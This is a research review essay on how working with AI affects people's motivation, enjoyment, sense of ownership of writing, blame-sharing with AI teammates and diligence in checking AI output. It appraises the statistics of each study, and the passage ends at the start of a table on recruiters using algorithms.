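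The paper treats the skipping as a sign of lower persistence and motivation. That may be right, but the people without AI may have skipped less because they were better prepared, having spent the whole session practising on their own. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the groups had just 85 and 83 people. The gap of 13 percentage points is about 0.4 of the AI group's standard deviation, with a margin of error of about 0.3.

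Contractor and Reyes found no such harm over a longer period. They gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose half the sessions to allow AI and forbade it in the rest, with proctors watching. A week later, everyone took a test and wrote another essay without help. The students who had been allowed AI scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the test (p = .068) and 0.24 higher on the essay (p = .083), but neither difference was statistically significant.

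How the students used AI seems to have mattered. Those who asked it to explain things kept most of their advantage on the test. Those who mainly let it write for them submitted much better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. This comparison is fragile because only 9% of the AI users mainly let it write for them, and students chose for themselves how to use the tool.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Participants did the reading problems immediately after losing access to the AI, when frustration or lack of practice would matter most. The students were tested after a week's break, on material they had used AI to learn. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, participants also did the solo task straight away, but it was a different task, so they had less reason to be out of practice.

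### Four experiments from one team

The experiments average about 890 people each. By Lehr's rule, a comparison of two groups of 445 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.19. The same drop appeared repeatedly in samples this large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the same team designed and analysed all four experiments. Such internal replication protects against flukes much better than against a flaw the experiments share. If participants guessed the hypothesis in one experiment, they probably guessed it in the others. If the first rating was unusually high because people enjoyed using ChatGPT, that would also happen in each experiment. An independent team might choose different questions, or notice something about the procedure that the original researchers took for granted.

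The best comparison for online experiments comes from *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues. They took 41 social science experiments that other researchers had run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and published between 2015 and 2018, and had 162 social scientists bet on which results would hold up. They then chose to repeat the 12 experiments that the bettors rated most likely to hold up, the 12 rated least likely, and 2 picked at random.

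This design is good for testing whether experts can spot a weak study, but it makes the base rate harder to estimate. The project deliberately repeated the safest and the most doubtful experiments, but only two of the 17 in the middle, so a simple success rate across the 26 is not the rate for all 41. The success rate of about half among the 274 repeated claims in the social sciences is probably a better starting point.

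We can be more optimistic than that about the drop in motivation, because the ChatGPT experiments were large. On average, they had three times as many participants as the original experiments in the decision-market project (which averaged 292) and nearly as many as the replications (1,018). A careful repeat would probably find the drop again, though it might be smaller. It is much less certain that it would show that using AI had made working alone less appealing, because most of the doubts are about what the drop means.

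Repeating the experiment need not be expensive. The decision-market project aimed for a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. If the original drop was about d = 0.4, meeting that standard would take roughly 300 people in each group.

### Enjoyment while using AI

Most other experiments measured how people felt about a task they did with AI, so they cannot show whether interest drops afterwards. They are relevant to the broader claim that AI makes work less interesting, but their results conflict.

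In the study by Contractor and Reyes, students with access to AI rated their enjoyment of the learning session 0.58 points (11%) higher than the other students, who averaged 5.22 on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference falls just short of significance (p = .063). About a third of the students with access never used the ChatGPT account they were given, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

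*Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) also found that people enjoyed tasks more overall when they used Microsoft's Copilot. The increase was clear for questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and for writing a poem. It disappeared when people reflected on their own memories, where an AI has little to contribute.

In a preregistered experiment with 400 people, Zhi and colleagues tested whether AI spoils the pleasure of reading poetry. Participants picked out features of three poems and explained their effect, with no help, with one AI-written interpretation, or with three. One interpretation improved their answers and increased their pleasure, a measure combining enjoyment, appreciation of the poem and confidence in interpreting it. Three interpretations improved only their answers. Pleasure increased only among people who had not studied humanities at college.

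People who relied heavily on the AI in that experiment did better but enjoyed themselves less. They chose how much to rely on it, so the heavy users may have been people who already disliked poetry. About half of the people who saw AI interpretations said they hadn't used them.

*If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei, Brewis and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on the other side. In this preregistered experiment, 225 students at British universities had ten minutes to describe uses for a printer of the year 2097 that could print anything. Researchers randomly assigned some students to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Everyone rated how much they enjoyed creative writing in general before the task, and how much they enjoyed the task itself afterwards. Mei and colleagues conclude that enjoyment fell among those who used ChatGPT and stayed about the same among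 those who didn't.

The detailed results are less consistent. The study divided the students into four groups, according to whether they were native English speakers and whether they had used ChatGPT before. The effect on enjoyment was significant only among the 58 students who were neither native speakers nor familiar with ChatGPT (p = .06, .62 and .66 in the other three groups). But each group had fewer than 60 or so people, split between two conditions, so the null results are weak evidence too. Also, 27% of the students assigned to ChatGPT let it do the entire task, which left them very little to enjoy.

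Carson and colleagues report the largest differences. They asked 201 American and 250 British adults, all regular AI users, to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Intrinsic motivation was lower for the AI-assisted work in both samples, by 0.85 and 0.60 points on a 7-point scale. (The paper gives these as effects of 0.50 and 0.41, which it calculates from the spread of each person's difference between the two works.)

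But these people had chosen long before the study which projects to do themselves, and they may well have kept the ones they cared about and handed the rest to AI. In that case, low motivation led to the use of AI and not the other way round. The questions were also about people's reasons for making the work, such as expressing their true self, rather than whether they found it interesting. Carson and colleagues randomised the order in which people recalled the two works, but that doesn't solve either problem.

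How much the AI leaves for the person to do may affect enjoyment more than whether the task is a chore or creative work. The poem results from Copilot and from Zhi and colleagues don't fit the idea that people enjoy AI help with chores and resent it in creative work. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that a passive role early in a creative task can lower both satisfaction and quality, perhaps especially for stronger writers. This would fit the results for the students who let ChatGPT describe the printer and the poetry readers who liked one interpretation better than three. So far it is a pattern across different experiments, and confirming it for enjoyment would take an experiment that assigns people to larger or smaller roles on the same task.

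### Watching what people choose to do

The long-standing alternative to a motivation questionnaire is to offer people a choice and see whether they go on with the task.

In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, a working paper from Ca' Foscari University of Venice, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) had 360 participants write a short text, with or without ChatGPT, about what they would create if they could make something with their thoughts. They recorded every request to the AI and had outside raters judge how creative the texts were. They included no scale for motivation or effort, so the study does not show whether using ChatGPT affected either. The number of requests is not a substitute for such a scale, because someone might send many out of curiosity or because they would rather not think.

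Their payment scheme had little effect on the quality of the texts or on how people used the AI, which is indirectly relevant here. Some participants earned more if their text scored higher, while others had the same chance of a prize whatever they wrote. People evidently didn't need to be paid for quality to write a decent paragraph, though a 15-minute laboratory task may be too short for anyone to lose interest.

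*Human-AI interaction in the workplace* (Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei, 2025), a registered trial, will include a direct test of interest after working with ChatGPT. The researchers plan to randomly assign people to design a book cover, based on a summary of the book, with either another participant or ChatGPT. They aim to recruit 900 people, 600 of them in human pairs. Afterwards, participants will rate their enjoyment and their sense of competence, autonomy and connection, then choose between a similar creative task and a repetitive one. The length of the repetitive task will vary, so the researchers can estimate how much tedious work people will accept to avoid the creative task, or how much shorter the repetitive task would have to be before they gave up the creative one.

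The registry lists the trial as in development, with an end date of January 2029 and no results. Its planned sample is large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.87 points on a 0-to-10 scale of willingness to repeat the task. The pilot's standard deviation was 3.68, which makes that difference a d of about 0.24, so the trial should be able to detect an effect as large as the 11% figure suggests.

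Even a clear result would not settle the claim by Wu and colleagues, because the trial has no group that works alone. If people are less keen to continue after working with ChatGPT, they may be missing the company of another person, and Corgnet and colleagues predict that people will feel less connected to an AI co-worker. Adding a group that designs the first cover alone, and then asking everyone to design a second one without help, would also test the return to solo work.

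## Feeling that AI-assisted writing is one's own

How much an AI leaves for a person to do may affect whether they enjoy a task, but it has a much clearer effect on psychological ownership, the feeling that the work is their own. At least seven research teams, including those behind the negotiation and personal-goals experiments, have compared work done with and without a language model. In all seven comparisons, people who used the model felt less ownership. But they had also done less of the writing, so they may simply have been reporting that fact.

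### How researchers measure ownership

Studies measure ownership in several ways. Chi and colleagues asked how strongly people agreed with four statements, such as "I feel like these are *my* goals". Other teams asked people to rate their contribution to the content, or to estimate what share of an essay was theirs. Someone could answer those last two questions accurately without feeling anything about the work.

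According to the theory behind most of these questionnaires, people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, knowing it well and putting effort into it. That feeling could then lead to more effort because, in terms of the Collective Effort Model, they might value a good result more and so check the work more carefully.

But ownership could also make people worse at criticizing their own work. Chi and colleagues mention the IKEA effect, in which people value a product more after assembling it themselves, whatever its quality. Someone who feels a report is theirs might spend longer polishing it and still be slower to admit its main argument is wrong.

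Because effort is supposed to create ownership, a correlation between the two doesn't show that ownership makes anyone work harder.

### Postcards from a ghostwriter

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to imagine a trip to New York and post four postcards from it on a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone and produced the other three with GPT-3, an early language model. They could change up to 30 words of one of these three, could choose another from three versions, and had to accept the last as it was. They then moved a slider between "me" and "AI" to show whom each text should belong to.

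People mostly placed the machine-written postcards nearer to "AI", and being able to edit or choose the text made no detectable difference. But when they filled in a blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI on each machine-written postcard. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect.

People credited the AI much more often when the form listed it as a possible author. In a preregistered second experiment, 96 people chose the author of a postcard they couldn't change from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them (74%) credited the AI. In the first experiment, 7 of 30 people credited the AI for the same kind of postcard. The experiments differed in other ways too, but many people in the first may not have thought of listing a program as an author. The name on a postcard also usually tells the reader who sent it, so people who gave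 their own name weren't necessarily taking credit for work they knew wasn't theirs.

In the second experiment, each person also received a postcard supposedly written by a human called Sasha, and 79 of the 96 credited a human ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues report that this differs highly significantly from the 71 who credited the AI, with a McNemar statistic of 31.92. Their counts can't produce that figure, because the test uses only the people who credited one ghostwriter but not the other. Since the two totals differ by eight, the statistic can be at most 8. It could be as low as 1.5, which would not be significant.

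### Longer prompts

The postcard writers had little say over what the AI wrote. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, varied how much people told the model. Thirty-one people each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. They wrote one story alone. For the other three, they wrote prompts of at least 3, 50 and 150 words respectively, and GPT-3.5 wrote the stories.

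The ownership score averaged four ratings on a 7-point scale, one of which was about responsibility. It was 1.80 with the shortest prompts, 3.90 with the middle ones, 4.57 with the longest and 6.29 for stories that people wrote alone. In a second experiment, 34 people wrote prompts of up to 250 words, longer than the story. The ownership score stayed between 4.54 and 4.70, compared with 6.19 for writing alone.

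This plateau suggests that effort alone doesn't create ownership. In the first experiment, people wrote about 160 words for the longest prompts and 171 for their own stories, and their ratings of effort and mental demand did not differ significantly between the two. Yet they felt much less ownership when they wrote prompts and the model turned their words into a different text.

Joshi and Vogel report a strong correlation between effort and ownership in their first experiment (0.66), but their design largely produced it. A three-word prompt takes almost no effort and gives almost no control over the story. The correlation was much weaker in the second experiment, where every prompt was long. Ownership can't have influenced effort in either experiment, because people rated their ownership after the story was finished and couldn't revise it.

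A third experiment changed effort directly by making people hold down the button to submit a short prompt, for up to 20 or 60 seconds. The wait shrank as they wrote more. Average prompt length rose from 35 words to about 75. This shows that making short prompts slower to submit can lead people to contribute more, whether or not they feel ownership first.

### The MIT essay study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) attracted far more press coverage than the other studies. The researchers recruited 54 people from five universities around Boston and randomly assigned 18 to each of three groups, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Participants attended three sessions over four months and had 20 minutes to write each essay while a headset recorded their brain activity. After each session, interviewers asked those with a tool how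 much of the essay was theirs. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group claimed full ownership.

| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

These counts only partly support the abstract's claim that ownership was lowest in the ChatGPT group. In the first session, only ChatGPT users (three of them) said that none of the essay was theirs, but fewer search-engine users than ChatGPT users claimed full ownership.

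Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p-values of about .03, .34 and .02 for the difference between ChatGPT and no tools in the three sessions. The first p-value is doubtful because the published answers cover only 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users. It rises to about .10 if the other three are left out.

Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which nine ChatGPT users wrote without tools and nine people who had worked without tools used ChatGPT. Eight of the nine who now wrote without tools claimed full ownership, compared with five of the nine who now used ChatGPT. These groups are far too small for a firm conclusion, but the answers seem to reflect how people had just written rather than how they had written for months.

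In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, a stricter standard than the usual 80%. They also object that Kosmyna and colleagues reported interview answers for only some participants without explaining why, and described the fourth session's quoting results in opposite ways in two places. Many of their other criticisms concern the brain recordings, where it is unclear how the team corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests. On the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues ask readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary.

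Stanković and colleagues point out that the interviews asked about authorship, so the groups may have differed in "what they objectively created themselves" rather than in how much the writing felt like their own. This is the most important objection, and it would apply even to a much larger study.

### Who leads the work

Larger experiments have since tested whether people can use AI without losing so much of their sense of ownership. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people in Britain to think of new uses for car parts, such as cameras. In the model-led version, people typed an idea of up to ten words, GPT-4.1 rewrote it, and they could then edit the result. In one human-led version, people developed the idea themselves, with analogies and questions from the model. Other groups received suggestions, an ordinary chat window or no AI.

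Participants' sense of ownership averaged 6.11 out of 7 without AI, 5.71 with the questions and 5.03 in the model-led version (d = 0.57 between the last two). Innovation staff at a car manufacturer rated the ideas from both AI versions above those of people without AI, so people could get better ideas from the model and keep most of their sense of ownership.

The ten-word limit probably contributed to this difference, because it applied only to the model-led group. In a preregistered second experiment, 640 people invented products for students, and everyone had the same 15-word limit for their first idea. The difference was still 0.49. Maier and colleagues also added a model-led version with several rounds, in which people chose among the model's suggestions. Ownership in that group was 1.33 standard deviations below the question group, so being able to choose seems to add little to ownership,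 as with the postcards.

People who found the task more demanding did not reliably feel more ownership either. In the first experiment, people who received suggestions found the task almost as demanding as those who answered questions (58 and 60 out of 100, compared with 41 in the model-led group), but they did not feel significantly more ownership than the model-led group. Across all participants, rated workload explained only 3% of the variation in ownership.

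Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, studied professional writing with an AI that supplied one sentence at a time, and only on request. Their 176 participants wrote an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. Participants' sense of ownership was 0.85 to 1.0 points lower for the two documents written with AI than for the email. The documents also differed in type, which weakens the comparison, because people may feel closer to an email than to a proposal regardless of AI help.

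Their other result is more informative. Half of the participants received suggestions matched to a sample of their own writing. These participants felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the rest, even though the AI's share of their text was about 5 percentage points higher.

### A feeling, or an accurate report?

The finding that people feel AI-assisted writing is less their own is probably the most repeatable result about people and AI. Joshi and Vogel found it twice, as did Maier and colleagues, and other teams found it with different tasks, models and questions. A careful repeat would be much more likely than not to find it again. The size of the drop may not repeat as well, since it depends on what people contribute.

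| Study | What people contributed | Drop in ownership on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and Vogel | A prompt of at least 3 words | 4.5 |
| Joshi and Vogel | A prompt of 50–100 words | 2.4 |
| Chi and colleagues | A reflection, from which the model wrote goals | 2.0 |
| Joshi and Vogel | A prompt of 150–200 words | 1.7 |
| Maier and colleagues | A ten-word idea, with a chance to edit the rewrite | 1.1 |
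| Zhang and colleagues | Their own draft, with suggested sentences | 0.85–1.0 |
| Maier and colleagues | An idea developed by answering questions | 0.4 |

The teams used different questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews two experiments that fit the same pattern. Ownership fell more when the AI suggested paragraphs than when it suggested sentences, and more when it acted as the writer than as the editor.

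Feeling less ownership of AI-assisted writing is roughly what one would expect if people were accurately reporting their share of the work, so it is not in itself evidence of psychological harm.

Feelings of ownership don't depend only on what the person contributed, so they are not an entirely accurate report of it. The style-matched suggestions raised ownership even though people contributed a smaller share of the text. In the second postcard experiment, people had no influence over either text, yet they felt slightly more ownership when they believed that an AI had written it than when they believed a human had (d = 0.21). Chi and colleagues cite this figure as the loss of ownership from AI help, which is a different comparison. In the goals experiment, people with less general confidence in their abilities lost more ownership, although the procedure was the same for everyone.

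In the MIT study, 12 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group said their third essay was entirely theirs, although Kosmyna and colleagues describe the group's third essays as mostly copied and pasted with minimal editing. Either many of the participants overstated their share of the writing, or the description doesn't fit most of the group.

When people say how much a text feels like their own, they seem to be reporting mainly who did the work, with some feeling added. That feeling can move in the opposite direction to their contribution, so their sense of ownership is a poor guide to how much thought they put into the text.

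### Does less ownership lead to less checking?

None of these writing experiments tested whether people who feel less ownership check, revise or defend the work less, which is the important question for human oversight. The researchers did not plant mistakes in a text to see who caught them, nor did they ask people to defend it against a critic. Several of the procedures also gave participants little chance to revise. Joshi and Vogel's participants couldn't change the finished story, and people in the goals experiment had to retype the model's goals word for word.

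Maier and colleagues measured ownership and also examined what people did with the model's output. They coded 20 conversations from each of the four AI groups. In the model-led group, 90% of people accepted the rewrite without adding anything. This looks like what they call algorithmic loafing, or adopting a system's output with little reflection. But across the coded conversations, how much people developed their ideas did not correlate significantly with how much ownership they felt.

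That null result is weak evidence, since a sample of 80 could easily miss a correlation of 0.2. The 90% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because experts gave the model-led ideas the highest average rating of any group. People may have read the rewrite, seen that it was good and left it alone for that reason.

Kosmyna and colleagues asked people to quote a sentence from their essay, which requires at least some attention to the text. In the first session, none of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted one correctly, compared with 16 of the 18 people without tools. Once participants knew the question was coming, 14 ChatGPT users succeeded in the second session and 12 in the third. They may only have memorised a sentence, but expecting the question seems to have changed how they treated the text. The study can't show whether feeling that the essay was their own contributed to this change.

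The goals experiment is still the best evidence that ownership affects later behaviour, but it has further limits. People reported their own actions, and 138 of the 470 did not return for the follow-up. Those who wrote their own goals could also choose things they already planned to start, which would make them more likely to act whether or not ownership mattered.

A direct test would have to change how much people feel the writing is their own without changing how much of the work they do. Everyone could outline a report, and a model could turn each outline into a draft containing the same planted errors. Half of the drafts would imitate the style of the person who wrote the outline. Researchers would count the errors people corrected and record whether they defended or abandoned a faulty argument when someone challenged it.

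Such a test would need to be large. If ownership scores vary about as much as in the experiments by Maier and colleagues, the 0.43-point effect of style matching is about 0.3 standard deviations. If a third of that carried over into checking, the effect would be d = 0.1, and by Lehr's rule the experiment would need about 1,600 people per group. An experiment that required longer prompts would need fewer people, because it would change ownership more. But people who write a longer prompt also know more about what the text should say, and they might catch more errors for that reason alone.

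## Experiments in which people felt more responsible beside an AI

People can feel that a text isn't theirs and still accept responsibility for it. If working with AI made people feel more responsible, it might also make them more careful. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four online studies with 1,801 people. In all four, participants assigned a person more of the responsibility for a mistake when that person's teammate was an AI than when the teammate was human.

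All four are vignette studies. Participants read about a two-member bank team that assessed loan applications, then learned that an audit had held the team responsible for a mistake. The description didn't indicate which member had caused it. In Study 1, 302 people imagined being on the team. The mistake was that the bank had limited clients' loans based on their backgrounds instead of their ability to repay. Participants moved a slider between "You" and their teammate to show who was more responsible. On a scale where 100 means "entirely me", people with an AI teammate averaged 47.81 and people with a human colleague averaged 40.81 (d = 0.24).

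| Study and mistake | Person judged | Teammate is an AI | Teammate is human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Oneself | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| 2: falsified records | An employee | 64.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
| 2: filing error | An employee | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | Oneself | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
| 4: discrimination | An employee | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |
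| 4: discrimination | Oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |

Study 1 would not be convincing alone. Its p-value rises from .036 to .058 when the analysis includes which end of the slider said "You". By Lehr's rule, detecting an effect of 0.24 takes about 280 people per group, and Study 1 had about 150. But the other five comparisons found effects in the same direction that were larger and had p-values below .001, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole set. The main weaknesses are that one team ran all four studies, preregistered none of them, and used the same fictional bank in each.

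### A larger share of the blame

In Study 1, people with an AI teammate averaged 47.81, which is within the margin of error of an even split of the blame. People with a human colleague put more than half of the blame on the colleague. The gap could therefore mean that people are less willing to blame a machine than a co-worker, without feeling any more responsible themselves.

The slider can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures only how people divide responsibility. Suppose someone working with a colleague would rate their own responsibility at 60 out of 100 and the colleague's at 80. Their share is 60/140, or 43%. With an AI teammate, the same person might rate both at 40, which makes their share 50%. The slider would record an increase, although the person feels a third less responsible than they did with the colleague. Separate ratings for each teammate would have shown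 the difference.

From Study 2 onwards, Nyilasy and colleagues averaged answers on three sliders, one of which asked who should take most of the punishment. A bank can discipline an employee but not a piece of software, so people would assign more punishment to the human even if they thought the AI equally at fault. This may be one reason the later effects are larger. The data are public, so another researcher could drop that question and see how much of the effect remains.

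Participants could also blame only the employee or the AI, not the company that built the AI or the bank that had paired it with the employee. Someone who thought the bank was mainly at fault may have blamed the employee instead, because the employee is a person who works for the bank.

Nyilasy and colleagues consider it remarkable that the effect overcomes people's tendency to protect themselves from blame. In Study 4, which compared the two tendencies directly, people gave themselves about 9 points less responsibility than they gave an employee called Jo in the same position, while having an AI teammate raised the human's share by about 10 points. The two tendencies therefore roughly cancel out.

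The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed. In Study 2, most people divided the blame roughly evenly between two humans, but there was no similarly common answer for a human and an AI, and ratings were about twice as spread out.

### Why people might excuse the AI

The proposed explanation is autonomy. People hold someone who had little choice less responsible for an act, and they may see an AI as confined to its instructions in a way that an employee is not. In Study 2, participants used six more sliders to rate which teammate had more freedom, independence and say in how to do the work. They rated the human as having much more autonomy when the teammate was an AI (d above 1). In the researchers' statistical model, this difference accounts for 5.33 (44%) of the 12.15 points by which an AI teammate raised the human's responsibility.

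That figure is probably an overestimate. Nyilasy and colleagues measured autonomy but did not vary it, and they asked about it after participants had assigned responsibility. People who had just blamed the employee may have justified their answer by saying that the employee had more freedom. Both sets of questions also used a slider between the same two teammates, so anyone inclined to drag it towards the human would make the answers correlate.

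The researchers also tested two alternative explanations. In Study 3, they tested whether working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, leading them to claim mistakes to show that they matter. The type of teammate had no detectable effect on how threatened people felt, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. In Study 4, they tested whether people excuse an AI because it seems to have less of a mind. Participants rated the AI lower on abilities such as planning and telling right from wrong, but those ratings did not predict how they divided the blame.

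The evidence against the second alternative is weaker than it looks. Participants rated the teammate's mind by itself on a 7-point scale, but they rated both autonomy and responsibility by comparing the two teammates. This similarity in question format could be enough to make autonomy look like the better explanation. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, also found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more, and two of the three studies were experiments designed to change that perception.

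Nyilasy and colleagues suggest a direct test, which would vary how much freedom the AI has. If autonomy is the cause, the effect should shrink or reverse when the bank lets the AI approve loans by itself and the employee has to follow a fixed procedure. Until someone runs that study, their result may apply only to AI that people regard as a constrained assistant.

### Other comparisons, other answers

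Most studies that asked the question differently did not find a shift of responsibility towards the human. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story about a general who sends out a combat aircraft. Its pilot, either a human or an AI, bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Participants rated the pilot's and the general's responsibility separately, which avoids the problem with the slider. They were quite willing to hold the AI pilot morally responsible, and they partly excused the general when the pilot was an AI.

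In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had participants make a real decision about money. Two players chose between an equal split, which gave them and a third person 10 euros each, and a selfish one, which gave the two of them 12 euros each and the third person 2. The selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. For some participants, the other player was a computer that chose the selfish split as often as people had in earlier rounds. Participants rated their own responsibility and guilt before learning the outcome. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no effect of a computer partner on either rating, and only a small, non-significant effect on what people chose.

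Of these studies, this one is the closest to a live task, but its result is uncertain. An earlier conference version, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", which the 2018 version no longer finds.

Whether an AI raises or lowers the human's share of responsibility also depends on what it replaces. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, compared car warning systems with and without AI. People assigned some responsibility to the system when it used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical. People may see an AI as something between a tool and a colleague, which would reconcile this result with the bank studies. The human would then get more of the blame when an AI replaces a colleague and less when it replaces a simple alarm.

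Blame that people assign to an AI can also shift to its user or to the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. At first, 36% of them gave the AI some of the fault. They then learned that the law doesn't allow this and had to divide all the fault among the victim, the AI's user and the company that deployed it. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. People may therefore hold a user responsible partly because the rules don't let them blame the AI.

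### An AI at the table

The other result that seems to contradict the loafing studies comes from a group-discussion experiment. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners to play consultants advising a school. Each pair held three video discussions of about 12 to 15 minutes with a talking AI agent called Lisa. In one, Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak at any time. In another, she stayed at the edge of the screen until someone invited her in. In the third, participants had to leave the discussion to consult her in a private room.

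The researchers randomly assigned one member of each pair a strong starting opinion and the other a flexible one. Afterwards, participants answered questions about social loafing, adapted to ask how much of the work they had left to the AI. The 18 people with strong opinions reported less loafing when Lisa was at the table, but her position made no detectable difference among the 18 with flexible opinions.

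The experiment compared ways of presenting the same AI. Every discussion included the AI, so the experiment can't show that people try harder with an AI than without one.

The statistics are also fragile. Johnson and colleagues report p = .046 for the overall effect among people with strong opinions, but the test statistic they give (a chi-squared of 5.76 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to p = .056. The comparisons between the table and the other two positions have p-values of .026 and .045. Unless the researchers had already adjusted for making three comparisons, neither would pass a standard correction, which requires p < .017. They also analysed the two kinds of participant separately. With 18 people in each group, a significant result in one and a null result in the other don't show that the effect depends on having strong opinions.

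The paper is inconsistent about which positions differed. According to the text, people loafed less with Lisa at the table than in either of the other set-ups. According to a figure caption, they loafed less both with Lisa at the table and with her at the edge than when they consulted her in private. If the caption is right, the human partner may be the cause. In both shared set-ups, the partner could see how a person dealt with the AI, and people in the shouting experiments loafed less when others could evaluate their effort. If the text is right, the result is harder to explain. Most pairs invited Lisa from the edge to the table early on and kept her there, so the two shared set-ups would have been nearly the same for much of the discussion.

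Less reported loafing did not coincide with more reported checking, either. People with strong opinions said they paid the most attention to whether Lisa's claims were valid when she started at the edge, not when she was at the table. Someone designing a system that people are supposed to check would therefore choose a different layout depending on which questionnaire they used. Both questionnaires rely on people's accounts of their own effort, and in human groups such accounts reveal only a fraction of the loafing that researchers observe.

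### Blame is not effort

The bank studies measure how people divide blame after a failure, not how hard they work beforehand, so their results don't contradict the loafing experiments. An inspector could relax because the robot is usually right, miss a fault, and then sincerely accept the blame. In the circuit-board study, people who worked after the robot felt about as responsible as people who worked alone, but found fewer of the faults the robot had missed.

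Responsibility could still affect effort. In the Collective Effort Model, people who expect to take the blame for a bad result have more to gain from a good one, so they should try harder. But they would need to expect the blame while they are working, and the vignettes raised the question of responsibility only after the audit. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure behaviour such as reporting errors. They still suggest that organisations that tell employees to "own the outcome" of work with AI may be repeating something employees already feel strongly. This suggestion has weak support because participants only imagined being blamed. A better study would have people check applications containing a known number of errors, with either a human or an AI partner, and rate their own responsibility before they learn the result.

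Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) reviewed research on cooperation with machines in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* and concluded that AI neither consistently weakens nor consistently strengthens cooperation. People often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial, and in some studies they feel less guilty about exploiting one. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people played repeated rounds of a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Participants cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but this difference disappeared when they learned that they were playing a bot.

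By contrast, Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they assumed to be machines. An AI can also change how people treat each other. When pairs of people steered remote vehicles towards one another, automatic steering made them less likely to take turns giving way, even after the researchers switched it off.

The review is narrative, so its conclusion is a judgement about selected studies, not a calculated average. Cooperating in these games also means giving something up for a partner, which is different from paying attention during a dull inspection. A person who would cheat a bot out of money might still check its work carefully, perhaps because they don't trust it. However, the mixed results resemble those that Torka and colleagues found for human teams.

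## Professionals who use AI at work

Most experiments on effort when working with AI have used students or online panels, whose members had little to lose by doing badly. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applications with the help of algorithms of different quality. Recruiters with a better algorithm spent much less time on each application than those with a worse one, and people often cite the paper for the claim that workers stop trying once AI becomes good enough. But recruiters with the better algorithm spent about as long as those with no algorithm, and their yes-or-no decisions were about as accurate as those of the other two groups.

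### Recruiters with good and bad algorithms

The recruiters worked through an online freelance platform, had at least a year's experience and charged $40.25 an hour on average. Dell'Acqua paid each of them for one hour at their own rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. His advertisement described a personnel consultancy with large corporate clients, so the recruiters probably thought this was an ordinary job.

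Each recruiter decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a software post, going only by mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each applicant was. Recruiters clicked to open sections of a CV, and the website recorded their clicks and how long they spent.

Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no algorithm or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate theirs was. The recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with the algorithm, learning each time whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 applications, on which they got no feedback. Each algorithm's figure in the table is the average for recruiters without one plus the algorithm's estimated effect.

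| Accuracy of algorithm | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
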